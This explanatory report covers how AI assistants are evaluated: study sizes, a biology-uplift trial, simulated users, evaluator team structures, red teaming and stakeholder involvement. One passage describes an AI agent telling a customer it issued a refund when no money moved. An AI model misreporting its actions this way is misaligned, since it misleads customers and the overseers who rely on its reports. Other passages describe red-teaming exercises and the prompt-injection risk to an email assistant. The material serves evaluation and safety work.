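### How many people a study needs

Even 60,000 scripted tests would only show how the assistant replies. To find out how it affects people, the company could randomly assign volunteers to use either the assistant or another source of help, then compare the two groups.

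The size of this study depends on the smallest effect the company wants to detect. Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 2 points is *d* = 0.2. Researchers also conventionally choose a significance level of 5%, which gives a study of a harmless product a 5% chance of reporting a difference, and 80% power, which gives a study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

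With these choices, each group needs about 16/*d*² people. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 people in each group, and halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples that to 1,600.

At an invented price of $100 per participant, the smaller study would cost $80,000 and the larger one $320,000, before staff time and replacements for people who drop out. Large benchmarks also cost money. According to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, one run of HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. A company with 10 million weekly users can probably afford the larger study, but it will find it harder to delay a launch for the two months the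 study takes.

The formula uses the average effect, which can hide serious harm to a few people. If the assistant makes 1% of users worse off by one standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and the company would need 160,000 people in each group to detect it. Among the vulnerable 1%, the effect is one standard deviation, which in principle takes only 16 people in each group to detect. Whom the company recruits therefore matters far more than how many, provided it can identify vulnerable people beforehand. Often it can't, and it may have the least right to experiment on the people it most needs to study.

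### A trial with laboratory novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hazardous laboratory skills, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows these problems in practice. Weidinger and colleagues had suggested studying dangerous information at the interaction layer by measuring how much difficulty people have when they try to apply it, and the trial did something similar. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked through laboratory tasks without instruction. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

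Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). These numbers are far too small to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%. By a rough calculation, it would have needed about 400 people per group to raise that chance to 80%.

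After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have modestly reduced success or more than doubled it, but they estimated an 85.5% probability that it helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. A company that expects few participants to finish a task should plan from the start to measure partial progress, and run a pilot large enough to show how hard the task is.

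Benchmarks had suggested otherwise, since leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Some findings from the trial may help explain the gap. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. On the only task where enough people succeeded to allow a comparison, heavy users of AI did no better than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

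Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. Most participants were undergraduates, and a determined group with more skill, better tools and more time could get much more out of the same models. A small average uplift among novices is therefore only partly reassuring about severe misuse.

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later, on 18 February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and the researchers gave both to the AI group, so the treatment changed partway through. At that rate, the two companies would have released about six more models before the paper appeared. The 1.4-fold estimate is therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, though the observations about how beginners ask for help may stay relevant for longer.

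A company that runs its own trial doesn't have to wait for a paper, because its staff can see the results as soon as the last session ends. It can also write the protocol, get ethics approval and recruit volunteers before the model is ready. But the trial itself still takes eight weeks, and a company that releases a model every few months will be tempted to skip it.

### Simulated users as a substitute

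Using a language model to play the user could avoid the expense and delay of testing with real people. OpenAI already tests for emotional reliance this way, although Weidinger and colleagues raised doubts about the method in 2023. Studies comparing simulated users with real people have since mostly supported those doubts.

The people in these comparisons are often worse at asking for help than the simulated users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to another source of help. Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But in 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, participants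 often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes misled them, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026). Neither benchmarks nor simulated interactions had predicted these problems. All three models are now old, but even a newer model can't take an unmentioned symptom into account unless it asks about it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human users with simulated ones on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, normally played by a language model. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

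Differences in the transcripts may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also tended to supply every detail at once, while a person might say only that they need help with a return. More capable models did not reliably produce more realistic simulations. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but it resembled people less overall.

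Testing with simulated customers can also give a misleading picture of whom a product works for. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an agent on 18 of the retail tasks. They chose equal numbers of tasks from six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, which set its average success rate in simulation at 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company relying on the simulator would have estimated the success rate about right for the first group but overestimated it by more than ten percentage points for the second.

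Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately hard ones. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of how they classed the tasks. A task counted as hardest if the agent failed all five simulated attempts, and some of those failures will have been bad luck that another attempt would not repeat. This problem does not affect the difference between the two groups of speakers, because both groups faced the same tasks. The agent's score also depended on the simulator. On the full set of retail tasks, it scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

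Some researchers hope to solve the problem by training models specifically to imitate users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes one such model, trained on real conversations. It reports that assistants perform substantially worse with this model, which exposes weaknesses that don't show up with more cooperative simulators. Zhou and colleagues also found that a model of this kind lowered the agent's success rate, but they attribute this to the model's trouble following the instructions for its role. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Lower scores therefore do not prove that a simulator is realistic, because an agent can also fail when the simulator plays the customer badly.

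It is also hard to check automatically whether simulated users are realistic. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), researchers used a language model to judge which of two simulations was closer to a real user, then labelled a sample themselves. The model agreed with them 97.4% of the time when it rated the difference as large, and 80.5% when it rated it as smallest. Such a judge may be good enough to reject poor simulators, but it will often misrank two similar ones.

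Even these comparisons with people may make the simulators look more realistic than they are, because most of the people were playing a role. Participants in τ-bench studies have an assigned goal and no money at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulators with real purchases, and points out that a simulated customer cannot decline its assigned goal. The test for acute distress would have the same problem, because a simulated user instructed to keep talking will do so even after a clumsy sentence that might make a real person leave.

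Simulated users are still useful for finding failures and for checking that old failures have not returned in a new version. A company that wants to make claims about real users should follow Zhou and colleagues' advice and have people repeat a subset of the tests that covers each area of use and includes both easy and hard cases. If the people and the simulators rank two versions of the product differently, the company should rely on the people's ranking.

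### From the model to the product

Good evidence about a model may not apply to the product built on it. The invented company might have run its 1,000 conversations on the bare model. Its product could add memory of earlier conversations, a voice, and instructions to be warm and keep the user engaged. It could also add a filter that detects distress and shows the user local sources of help. These additions might make failures more or less common, and the company can't tell which from tests of the model alone.

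Palia and colleagues argue that a product may share its model's weakness but fail at a different rate than the model did in testing. For example, a model's results on prompt injection tests don't establish whether an office assistant with access to company email will leak secrets. Even if the model did badly, the product's access controls may stop it from reaching anything confidential. A company that wants to reuse a result has to identify what it has changed since the test and explain why the changes don't matter, or test again.

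Products that act for people are also difficult to evaluate because an agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did. An agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when no money has moved. Its action log shows what it requested and how the payment system responded, but the evaluator has to check the customer's account to confirm the refund, and the company's rules to see whether the customer was entitled to it. These checks require test accounts, copies of databases and people who know how the product works, so they are much more expensive than a general-purpose grader.

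An evaluator needs both the benchmark's result and the customer's opinion, and should look closely at the cases where they disagree. In Zhou and colleagues' study, τ-bench marked some conversations as failures, but people judged 70.6% of those to be successful. Sometimes the benchmark was too strict, since it requires an exact match with one expected outcome. But a customer can also leave satisfied because the agent wrongly told them that everything was in order.

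*The Illusion of Evaluation* is a position paper based on its authors' professional experience. Its twelve product examples are illustrations rather than real incidents, and it does not show how often evidence fails to transfer. Its argument doesn't depend on that frequency, because a company that has changed the product since the test has to give a reason to think the result still holds.

### Recording what the test cannot show

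Palia and colleagues propose a written record that links one version of a product, and one claim about it, to one decision. The record states what the evidence supports, what remains unknown, who has accepted the remaining uncertainty, and which changes would require a new test. Entries can include "not assessed" and "insufficient evidence". Palia and colleagues acknowledge that a company could fill in the form without thinking, and that nobody has yet studied whether such records improve decisions.

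For the invented assistant, the company might record that version 4 replied safely in 1,000 scripted English conversations, which supports the claim that it rarely fails when people express distress openly. The company would add that the failure rate in similar conversations could still be as high as 0.3%, that it has not tested indirect hints, other languages or the voice mode, and that nobody knows whether the replies lead people to seek help. The company would have to repeat the test if it replaced the model, added memory or changed the instructions about tone.

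## Teams, roles and reporting lines

A company needs people to design these tests, run them and record which questions they leave unanswered. Their place in the company matters nearly as much as their skill. An evaluator who answers to the manager responsible for the launch date will find it harder to report a serious failure, and one who has never worked with the product may not know where to look for it.

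### The work to be staffed

The hypothetical assistant, a general-purpose chatbot that some users write to in acute distress, needs at least nine kinds of work. One person can do several of them, and in a small company will have to.

| Work | What it involves for the assistant | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk foresight | Anticipating that people in distress will write to a general-purpose chatbot | The company learns of the risk from a newspaper |
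| Test design | Turning "makes users less likely to get help" into a measure, and deciding what result would matter | The team borrows a benchmark built for another purpose |
| User research | Finding out how people hint at distress and what they do after a reply | The scripts contain only people who say plainly how they feel |
| Data science | Working out sample sizes and margins of error | Managers read 1,000 passed tests as proof of safety |
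| Domain expertise | Judging, as a clinician, which replies are unsafe | The grading software passes any reply with a phone number in it |
| Engineering | Running the tests on the real product and protecting participants' data | Results arrive after the launch |
| Red teaming | Searching for conversations that make the assistant fail | Users find the rare, severe failures first |
| Policy | Writing the rules that define an unsafe reply | Two graders mark the same reply differently |
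| Accountability | Answering, as a named person, for the result and the response to it | Everyone assumes that someone else has dealt with it |

These jobs depend on each other. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, which describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) write that foresight works best in teams that understand both what is new about a system and how harm arises once people use it. A new evaluation normally starts as a pilot, and most then need several rounds of discussion between the model's developers and domain experts. A single meeting between clinicians and engineers, for example, is probably not enough.

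Companies can also underestimate the engineering work. Someone has to build the interfaces human raters use, protect sensitive data, and get results to colleagues quickly. Tests for rare failures need so many runs that they can strain the company's systems. Even designing a rater's task takes a mix of skills, because the designer has to know both how the benchmark calculates its score and what tires people out.

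The last row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with past disasters in other industries. It reports that organisations with strong safety records spread responsibility for safety widely but make it clear who decides. If a company names a junior evaluator as the accountable person but leaves the decisions to somebody else, the evaluator signs the safety report but cannot get anything changed. This resembles what the paper calls a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. For example, after an automated Uber car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

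### A central team, embedded specialists, or both

A company can put its evaluators in a central team that serves every product, or it can place them inside product teams, where they report to a product manager. It can also combine the two, typically by having specialists work inside the product teams from the first design onwards while a central team sets their methods, decides on their promotions and runs the assurance evaluations. The ratings below are judgements based on interviews with practitioners, not results of a controlled comparison between companies.

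| Arrangement | Independence | Product knowledge | Power to delay a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | High, if it reports to someone outside the product division | Low, because it sees many products briefly and often late | Strong with formal authority, weak without it |
| Embedded specialists | Low, because the product manager controls their time and targets | High | Weak, though they can prevent problems early |
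| Mix | Fairly high for the final tests | High | Strong if specialists have their own route to senior management |

The main weakness of a central team is limited capacity. Suppose it has ten evaluators and the company launches 40 products or features a quarter. If a proper evaluation takes three people six weeks, the team can complete about seven in a thirteen-week quarter, and the other 33 or so launches go ahead without one.

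*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible AI programmes. One interviewee, a director at a large technology company referred to as Siva, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. He was right about the capacity of small teams, but his confidence that his own staff would notice a problem was harder to justify.

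Central teams also tend to hear about products late. Several people told Ali and colleagues that their advice had shaped a product when the team asked for it at the design stage. But teams often came to them only after training the model, with a launch date already set. A central team usually copes by building general tools that many product teams can use. Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, see a basic mismatch here, because technology companies are good at solutions that work at scale, while harms depend on specific contexts. A toxicity filter can serve 40 products, but it won't detect that one of them gives bad advice to carers.

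Embedded specialists know the context but work under the product team's incentives. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Those embedded in product teams often had to express the value of their work in clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). If a better reply from the invented assistant led a distressed user to close the app and ring a friend, the evaluator would have done well, but the product team could see a failure because it lost twenty minutes of engagement.

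A large company should therefore probably choose the mix, even though specialists with one boss for their daily work and another for their promotion will get conflicting instructions. Kroll and colleagues also warn that overlapping responsibilities create coordination risks. A start-up with five employees can't have a separate team, but it can give the final test to somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, such as a board member or a contractor.

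### Why builders should not see the final test

The strongest reason to separate builders from evaluators is Goodhart's law, which can spoil a measure even when nobody is dishonest.

Suppose a team has twenty versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 5% in conversations about distress. The team runs all twenty on the same 200 prompts and keeps the version with the fewest failures. A typical version will fail about ten prompts, but some will fail fewer by chance. If the versions fail independently of each other, the best of the twenty will on average fail fewer than five, for an apparent failure rate of about 2.4%. On 200 new prompts, that version would fail about ten, because selecting it lowered only its apparent failure rate.

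Training on the results makes the distortion worse. If the builders notice that many of the failed prompts mention a break-up and add training examples about break-ups, the model gets better at handling break-ups, and its score improves more than its handling of distress in general. Test prompts can also end up in the training data by accident (data contamination), for example because somebody published them.

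Builders need to see failures to fix them, so not every test should be hidden. Weidinger and colleagues (2024) report that Google DeepMind used hidden prompts for its assurance evaluations, which covered critical safety categories and came before a decision on public release.

Hidden prompts lose their value if the evaluators handle failures carelessly. When a model fails, the builders will want to know why. If the evaluators hand over the failed prompts, these become development prompts, and somebody has to write new ones. If the evaluators give only a score, the builders can still submit one version after another until one passes, which repeats the problem of the twenty versions. The company should therefore use fresh prompts for each attempt, or at least limit the number of attempts and report it alongside the result, because a pass on the ninth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the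 first.

Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to correct, because neither the builders nor outside scientists can point out flaws in questions they have never seen. Weidinger and colleagues want the scientific community to scrutinise evaluation methods but acknowledge that full publication invites contamination. One compromise is to publish the method and the prompts that the company no longer uses.

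### Google DeepMind's account of itself

In 2024 Google DeepMind had two senior bodies for this work. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior experts, reviewed projects for ethics and safety, while its AGI Safety Council dealt with extreme risks from highly capable systems. Evaluators used a written policy that defined violations in areas such as child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy and harassment.

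The councils could also ask for new research. When reviewers looked at early multimodal models, they saw that the company needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias across combinations of input and output, such as a question about a photograph. The company then adopted existing tests and developed others. A product team might never have requested these tests, which came about because a senior body with no product to launch saw the need for them.

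Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn what the assurance evaluations measured, so that its members could interpret the results later. Other companies could do the same with little effort. Managers who learn what an evaluation measures only after seeing a bad score have an obvious motive to dispute the evaluation.

A separate body, the Human Behavioural Research Committee, reviewed evaluations that involved human participants. It checked that the people who would read harmful material had enough protections, including specialised training, a right to opt out, limits on working hours and a living wage.

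This is a company's description of itself, and Weidinger and colleagues do not say how many people did this work, who decided on their promotions, or whether either council had ever delayed a model. A panel that reviews a project does not necessarily have the power to stop it. They also call their account a snapshot of an approach that keeps changing, so it is weak evidence of how Google DeepMind organises its evaluators in 2026. Another company could separate development evaluations from assurance evaluations without either council, because the separation doesn't depend on any particular organisation chart.

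### Red teaming as the last step

Withholding the prompts does not make evaluators independent if their boss wants the product to pass. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) contains some of the clearest accounts of this pressure, based on interviews with 17 people in China involved in or close to the red teaming of generative AI. A "blue team" defends the system against the red teamers.

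Eleven participants said red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four placed it just before public release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive rework and a late launch. One participant said that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the blue team should win because this would avoid trouble later.

Another participant worked for an outside firm that tested an AI weather service. His team fabricated reports of weather disasters, which the managers at first thought could work as social media promotion. The team also got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied its data, exploiting a weakness in the architecture that the defenders could not fix. The managers then became furious and ordered the team to stop. As the client, they had the power to end the test even though the team had found the kind of flaw that red teaming is meant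 to find.

Few red teams drew on user research. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the work was meant to protect, participants gave vague and inconsistent answers, including people who believe others easily, teenagers, and "only consumers". One participant was on a four-person team working on a system that automatically posts comments on a social media platform. Each member monitored a different part of a list of banned keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond that list, so they could miss cruel comments that contained no banned words.

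Most of the participants' organisations made little use of user research in red teaming, but two examples suggest that it is feasible. One participant described a company that recruited particularly aggressive users as attackers, and a survey which found that older people who had received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust it again.

In several organisations, the same people both attacked the system and proposed the defences. One participant described a working day of studying new threats, designing and running attacks, analysing the results and recommending improvements. This saves money, and someone who has just broken a system may understand best how to repair it. But testers who know the defences well tend to attack where they expect to find faults. One participant said that red teamers who knew how colleagues had trained the model looked for faults along the same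 lines and became less creative. Combining the roles suits development testing, where speed and repair matter most. For an assurance evaluation, the company needs a tester who did not help build the defences.

The work often fell to people with little standing. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output. One woman said her team had gradually moved all testing for AI-generated pornography to women. Male colleagues who objected to the work had left or moved to other tasks, and managers thought women were less likely to quit.

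The sample limits what can be concluded from these findings. Seven of the 17 participants had ties to universities, including five whose main role was research, and they may know little about how a company prepares a launch. The counts of eleven and four add up to 15, the number of formal interviews held after two pilots. If the two groups do not overlap, the counts probably include all five researchers. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience in red teaming. Only two were women, so the account of how women came to do the most distressing work rests largely on one person. The study shows that these things happen, but it does not establish how often they happen in China or elsewhere.

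### Responsibility without authority

Western companies hired people for similar work years earlier. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) called them "ethics owners", because in corporate language a person who owns a project is responsible for it, often across several divisions. *Owning Ethics* found that their work conflicted with some of the industry's oldest commitments, including its faith in technical fixes and in markets, and risked being absorbed by them. For example, an ethics owner who concludes that a product should not use AI at all is not giving the company a technical fix or something to sell.

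Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed about responsible AI work, 11 did it as volunteers on top of their normal jobs, and 14 worked alone. Some volunteers did not know how to present the work in their performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model that was about to be released. Until then, the company had relied on employees with spare time to catch such problems, though a manager might take these cases as a sign that volunteering works.

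Much of the unrewarded work was getting colleagues to understand each other. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. It uses the term "bridging" for going beyond one's job description to explain fairness to other professions, connect abstract guidelines to a particular product, and reconcile different ideas of what to measure. One machine-learning engineer used spare time to write materials that taught the rest of the team about fairness. A company that wants clinicians, engineers and user researchers to work on the same test should expect to need someone to do this work, and should include it in that person's job description.

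Staff who had no resources for fairness work often attached it to something the company already required, a tactic Deng and colleagues call "piggybacking". If every product must pass a privacy assessment, an evaluator can add fairness questions to the form. The product team then has to answer them, even though the evaluator has no authority of their own. But practitioners worried that the tactic would compromise their aims. A privacy form covers what data the product holds, and an evaluator may have to oversimplify a question about whether the product patronises people with a regional dialect to fit it on that form.

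Without formal powers, staff also depended on personal relationships. A trust and safety worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave would find out who had influence in a product team before he presented his results. Another worker, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Dave and Kate were good at this, but relying on relationships makes evaluation uneven. A product with a sympathetic manager gets a thorough evaluation, while a more dangerous product may get none if its manager is indifferent.

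Reorganisations can undo such arrangements. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses in three months, and that he could not find out what earlier staff had learned or which projects they had tried. Several participants mentioned frequent reorganisations, but the researchers partly inferred that these destroyed working relationships. The inference is plausible, because an evaluator who has spent a year winning an engineer's trust has to start again when the engineer moves. A written rule that every launch needs an evaluation is more likely to survive a change of boss than a working relationship is, and a record of past tests lets a new team continue the work.

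The personal risks were greatest for people who objected close to a launch. One worker said calling loudly for more caution was risky because the process had no place for it. Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected to discover a serious problem and have to become a whistleblower without protection. He also thought the people who had to tell a team to abandon a launch were often too junior for that responsibility. Participants said staff from marginalised groups felt these pressures more. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported.

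All of these studies rely on people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. This could bias the findings in either direction, since unhappy employees may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have signed agreements not to discuss them. Most participants also worked on fairness or ethics in general, so their experience may not match that of a specialised evaluation team at an AI developer today. Ren and colleagues found similar problems in China several years later, but they knew the earlier research and may have been quicker to notice problems like those it described.

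### Whether a safety culture is enough

A company could try to build a safety culture, in which staff feel free to report problems and managers welcome bad news. Kroll and colleagues argue that such a culture makes certain actions legitimate, for example by allowing a junior pilot to overrule a senior one in an emergency. But the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the organisation has already accepted that it will sometimes take a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

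Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in temperatures below the rockets' designed range raised the risk of failure. People heard them, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from determining the decision. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department had the right expertise and ran a stress test that correctly showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and carried on as before. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

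Appointing an official critic is not enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect on a group when the dissent was not authentic or the others saw it as a formality. A critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. If a company includes its red team in the launch meeting but gives it no way to change the decision, the meeting may only look more rigorous.

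Kroll and colleagues chose disasters, in which the warnings had by definition failed, so their cases cannot show that culture is useless without authority, and they don't claim that it is. When an informal warning persuades a manager to fix something in time, there is no disaster to investigate. Kroll and colleagues also cite research in which team training improved safety by helping people to overcome hierarchy. The interviews by Ali and colleagues include cases where early advice changed a product, although the adviser had no power to insist. (Andrew Smart of Google Research co-wrote both works, so they are not entirely independent.) Culture and persuasion can therefore prevent some harm, but they are least reliable when a company most needs its evaluators to be heard, which is when a fix is expensive and the launch is close.

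Authority is also less effective without a safety culture. A head of safety who can block any launch cannot act on a problem if the staff who know about it are afraid to mention it.

Technology companies already have a working model of the combination in site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. A service might aim to be available 99.9% of the time, which leaves about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Engineers call this allowance the error budget, and once a team has used it up, new features may have to wait. Leaders can often overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think the system works because leaders commit to the limit in advance, so engineers don't have to argue for it from scratch in the week of a launch.

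An AI company could set a similar limit for unsafe replies, but enforcing it would be harder. An outage costs money immediately, and monitoring can detect it within minutes, whereas users' growing dependence on a chatbot is hard to see and may even raise revenue. Site reliability engineers also accept some failures so that they can release new features, which is reasonable when a page loads slowly but much less so when a reply discourages someone from seeking help. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that reliability serves a company's long-term interests. Where safety does not, they expect that the commitment will have to come from regulation or similar outside pressure.

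## Involving users, domain experts and affected people

An evaluation team with the authority to delay a launch may still not know which harms to look for. Most evaluators have never relied on the product in a crisis, treated someone who did, or dealt with the consequences of a friend's use. Users, domain experts and affected non-users can fill these gaps, but each group knows different things, so one can't substitute for another.

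Users can show how they use the product, including how they hint at distress, and can explain why they stopped reading a reply. But they may be poor judges of whether the reply was safe, because a warm answer that agrees with everything can feel better than one that suggests seeing a doctor. A psychiatrist can judge the reply's safety, but mostly meets people who have reached a clinic and may know little about those who never do.

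People who are affected by a product but don't use it can reveal harms that its customers don't experience. Suppose the hypothetical assistant ends every reply to a sad message with the same crisis line's number. Users lose nothing by this, and a clinician may approve of each reply. But the crisis line gets thousands of extra calls from people who aren't in crisis, so people in crisis have to wait longer. The volunteers who answer the phones will notice this, even if they have never used the assistant.

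### Being consulted and having power

A company can listen to users, domain experts and affected people without giving them a say in what it does. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about public planning, arranged forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from "manipulation" at the bottom to "citizen control" at the top. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) applies the ladder to commercial AI labs. It also describes a newer scale, whose levels are informing people, consulting them, involving them, collaborating with them and empowering them to decide.

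The company could inform people by publishing a system card for the assistant, and consult them by surveying them about its replies to people in crisis. Empowering them would go much further. For example, the company might agree not to launch a voice mode without the consent of a panel of former patients and carers.

How much power a participation method gives people depends on what the company does with their input. Groves and colleagues class citizens' juries as empowering and user testing as tokenistic, but a company can act against a jury's verdict, and it can promise in advance to fix anything that a tenth of its user testers misunderstand.

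### Who gets a say in commercial AI

Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside specialists in participation. The interviewees mentioned consultation most often, usually with domain experts rather than members of the public. Most had heard of more ambitious methods but could describe few cases of using them. They said the work was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and they often had to justify it to colleagues in terms of revenue.

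One employee of a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said colleagues treated a conversation with "some Black people" as proof that a product was fair. Many of the paper's most damning quotations come from this interviewee, so they show what can happen at one company but not how common it is.

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, none of them private companies, to see why the documents recommend involving people. The most common reasons were to share decision-making power and to understand the setting in which people will use a system, each found in guidance from 26 organisations. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them.

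About 58% of the practitioners involved people to understand their needs, while 11% wanted to give influence to people the system would affect. The table shows which people outside the company they involved and, for two groups, how many respondents expected their system to affect that group.

| Group | Respondents who involved the group | Respondents who expected to affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical end-users | 58% | |
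| Domain experts | 23% | |
| Affected non-users | 11% | 32% |
| General public | 4% | 28% |

The percentages in each row describe mostly different respondents. According to the detailed results, only 6 of the 42 respondents who expected to affect non-users had involved any non-users, and only 3 of the 37 who expected to affect the public had involved the public.

Kallina and colleagues found no significant link between expecting to affect a group and involving it, but their data can't support their conclusion that the two are independent. Only five respondents had involved the public, three of the 37 who expected an effect on it and two of the other 93, and numbers this small could easily hide a large difference. The survey gives much better evidence that involvement is rare.

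Involvement also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which companies usually run after deciding what the product is for. Testers at that stage can get a confusing button moved, but they will rarely persuade the company that a chatbot is the wrong way to help bereaved people. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with its intended users or affected non-users. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about publicity: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

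Respondents building systems for regulated industries were more likely than others to have brought in an external risk assessor (17% versus 2%), but not to have involved the general public (3% versus 5%). This compares different kinds of companies, so it cannot show that regulation caused the difference, but it suggests that a legal duty to assess risk will not automatically lead companies to involve affected people.

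Of the 130 respondents, 99 came from Prolific, a paid online panel. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related filters and self-reported experience. About 84% lived in Europe, 82% were men, and a quarter had worked on AI systems for less than a year. Only 30% described a product for the general public. The survey is therefore better evidence about ordinary commercial AI than about the few companies that train the largest models. Those companies have published accounts of their own efforts, which give more detail on who took part and what resulted.

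### Matched testers at Google DeepMind

Many red teams pay little attention to who their testers are or whom the testing is meant to protect. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at Google DeepMind that made the testers' identities part of the design. The 313 participants, all living in the United States, produced and judged 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models in January 2024. Some only attacked the model, some only judged the results, and many did both.

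Software assembled a different set of instructions for each attack, specifying which rule to make the model break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The attacker chose a topic. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target by race, gender or both, and the people who judged the conversation normally belonged to that group. For example, two Black women would judge whether an attacker had made the model demean Black women. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged conversations in their own fields.

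Judges from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for judges from outside the group, but its tables give 38–39%, which fits the separate results for hate speech and stereotypes much better. The difference between the two groups of judges is therefore probably six or seven percentage points rather than fifteen. It was clear for hate speech (50% against about 41%) but could easily be due to chance for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

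Matched judges' higher rate of flagging does not prove that they are more accurate, because there is no independent way to check whether a remark demeans a group. But they more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders may not recognise. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that the people a remark targets have a better claim to decide whether it is offensive. Matching the attackers made no clear difference, as they broke the intended rule in 26% of attempts against their own group and 29% against other groups. A company that can match only some of its testers should therefore start with the judges.

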